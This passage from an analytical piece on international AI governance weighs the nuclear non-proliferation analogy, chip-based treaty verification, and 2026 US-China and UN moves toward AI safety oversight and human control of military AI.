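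Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close, because nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and is a reminder that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious forms of control. Other researchers defend a narrower analogy. Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying past nuclear agreements if verification focused on chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released model weights have no nuclear equivalent.

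These replies give good reasons to study nuclear history but weaker reasons to copy the IAEA. The agency's inspectors caught North Korea within months, but its penalties did not stop the country from building a bomb. An AI body with the same powers would probably have the same problem, despite the differences between chips and uranium.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what makes it stable.

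### Where governments stand

The United States and China have started to talk, but neither has publicly offered to accept a penalty. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help them exchange warnings, which is among the weakest forms of enforcement.

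Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

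Xi's language is closer to what a treaty would need, but supporting human control in general is easy. A better test would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Trump's objections are more explicit, and his domestic policy matches them. In September he brought together technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The industry is divided, as executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

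In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

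The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be held accountable like the makers of aircraft and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The starting point he suggested includes no penalty for a government that breaks the rules. This may be deliberate, since governments could agree on tests and shared standards much sooner than on sanctions, and a body like ICAO needs standards before it can audit anyone. But Guterres cannot make any government negotiate, and the framework would need the support of an American president who had rejected global regulation four days before the Barbados speech.
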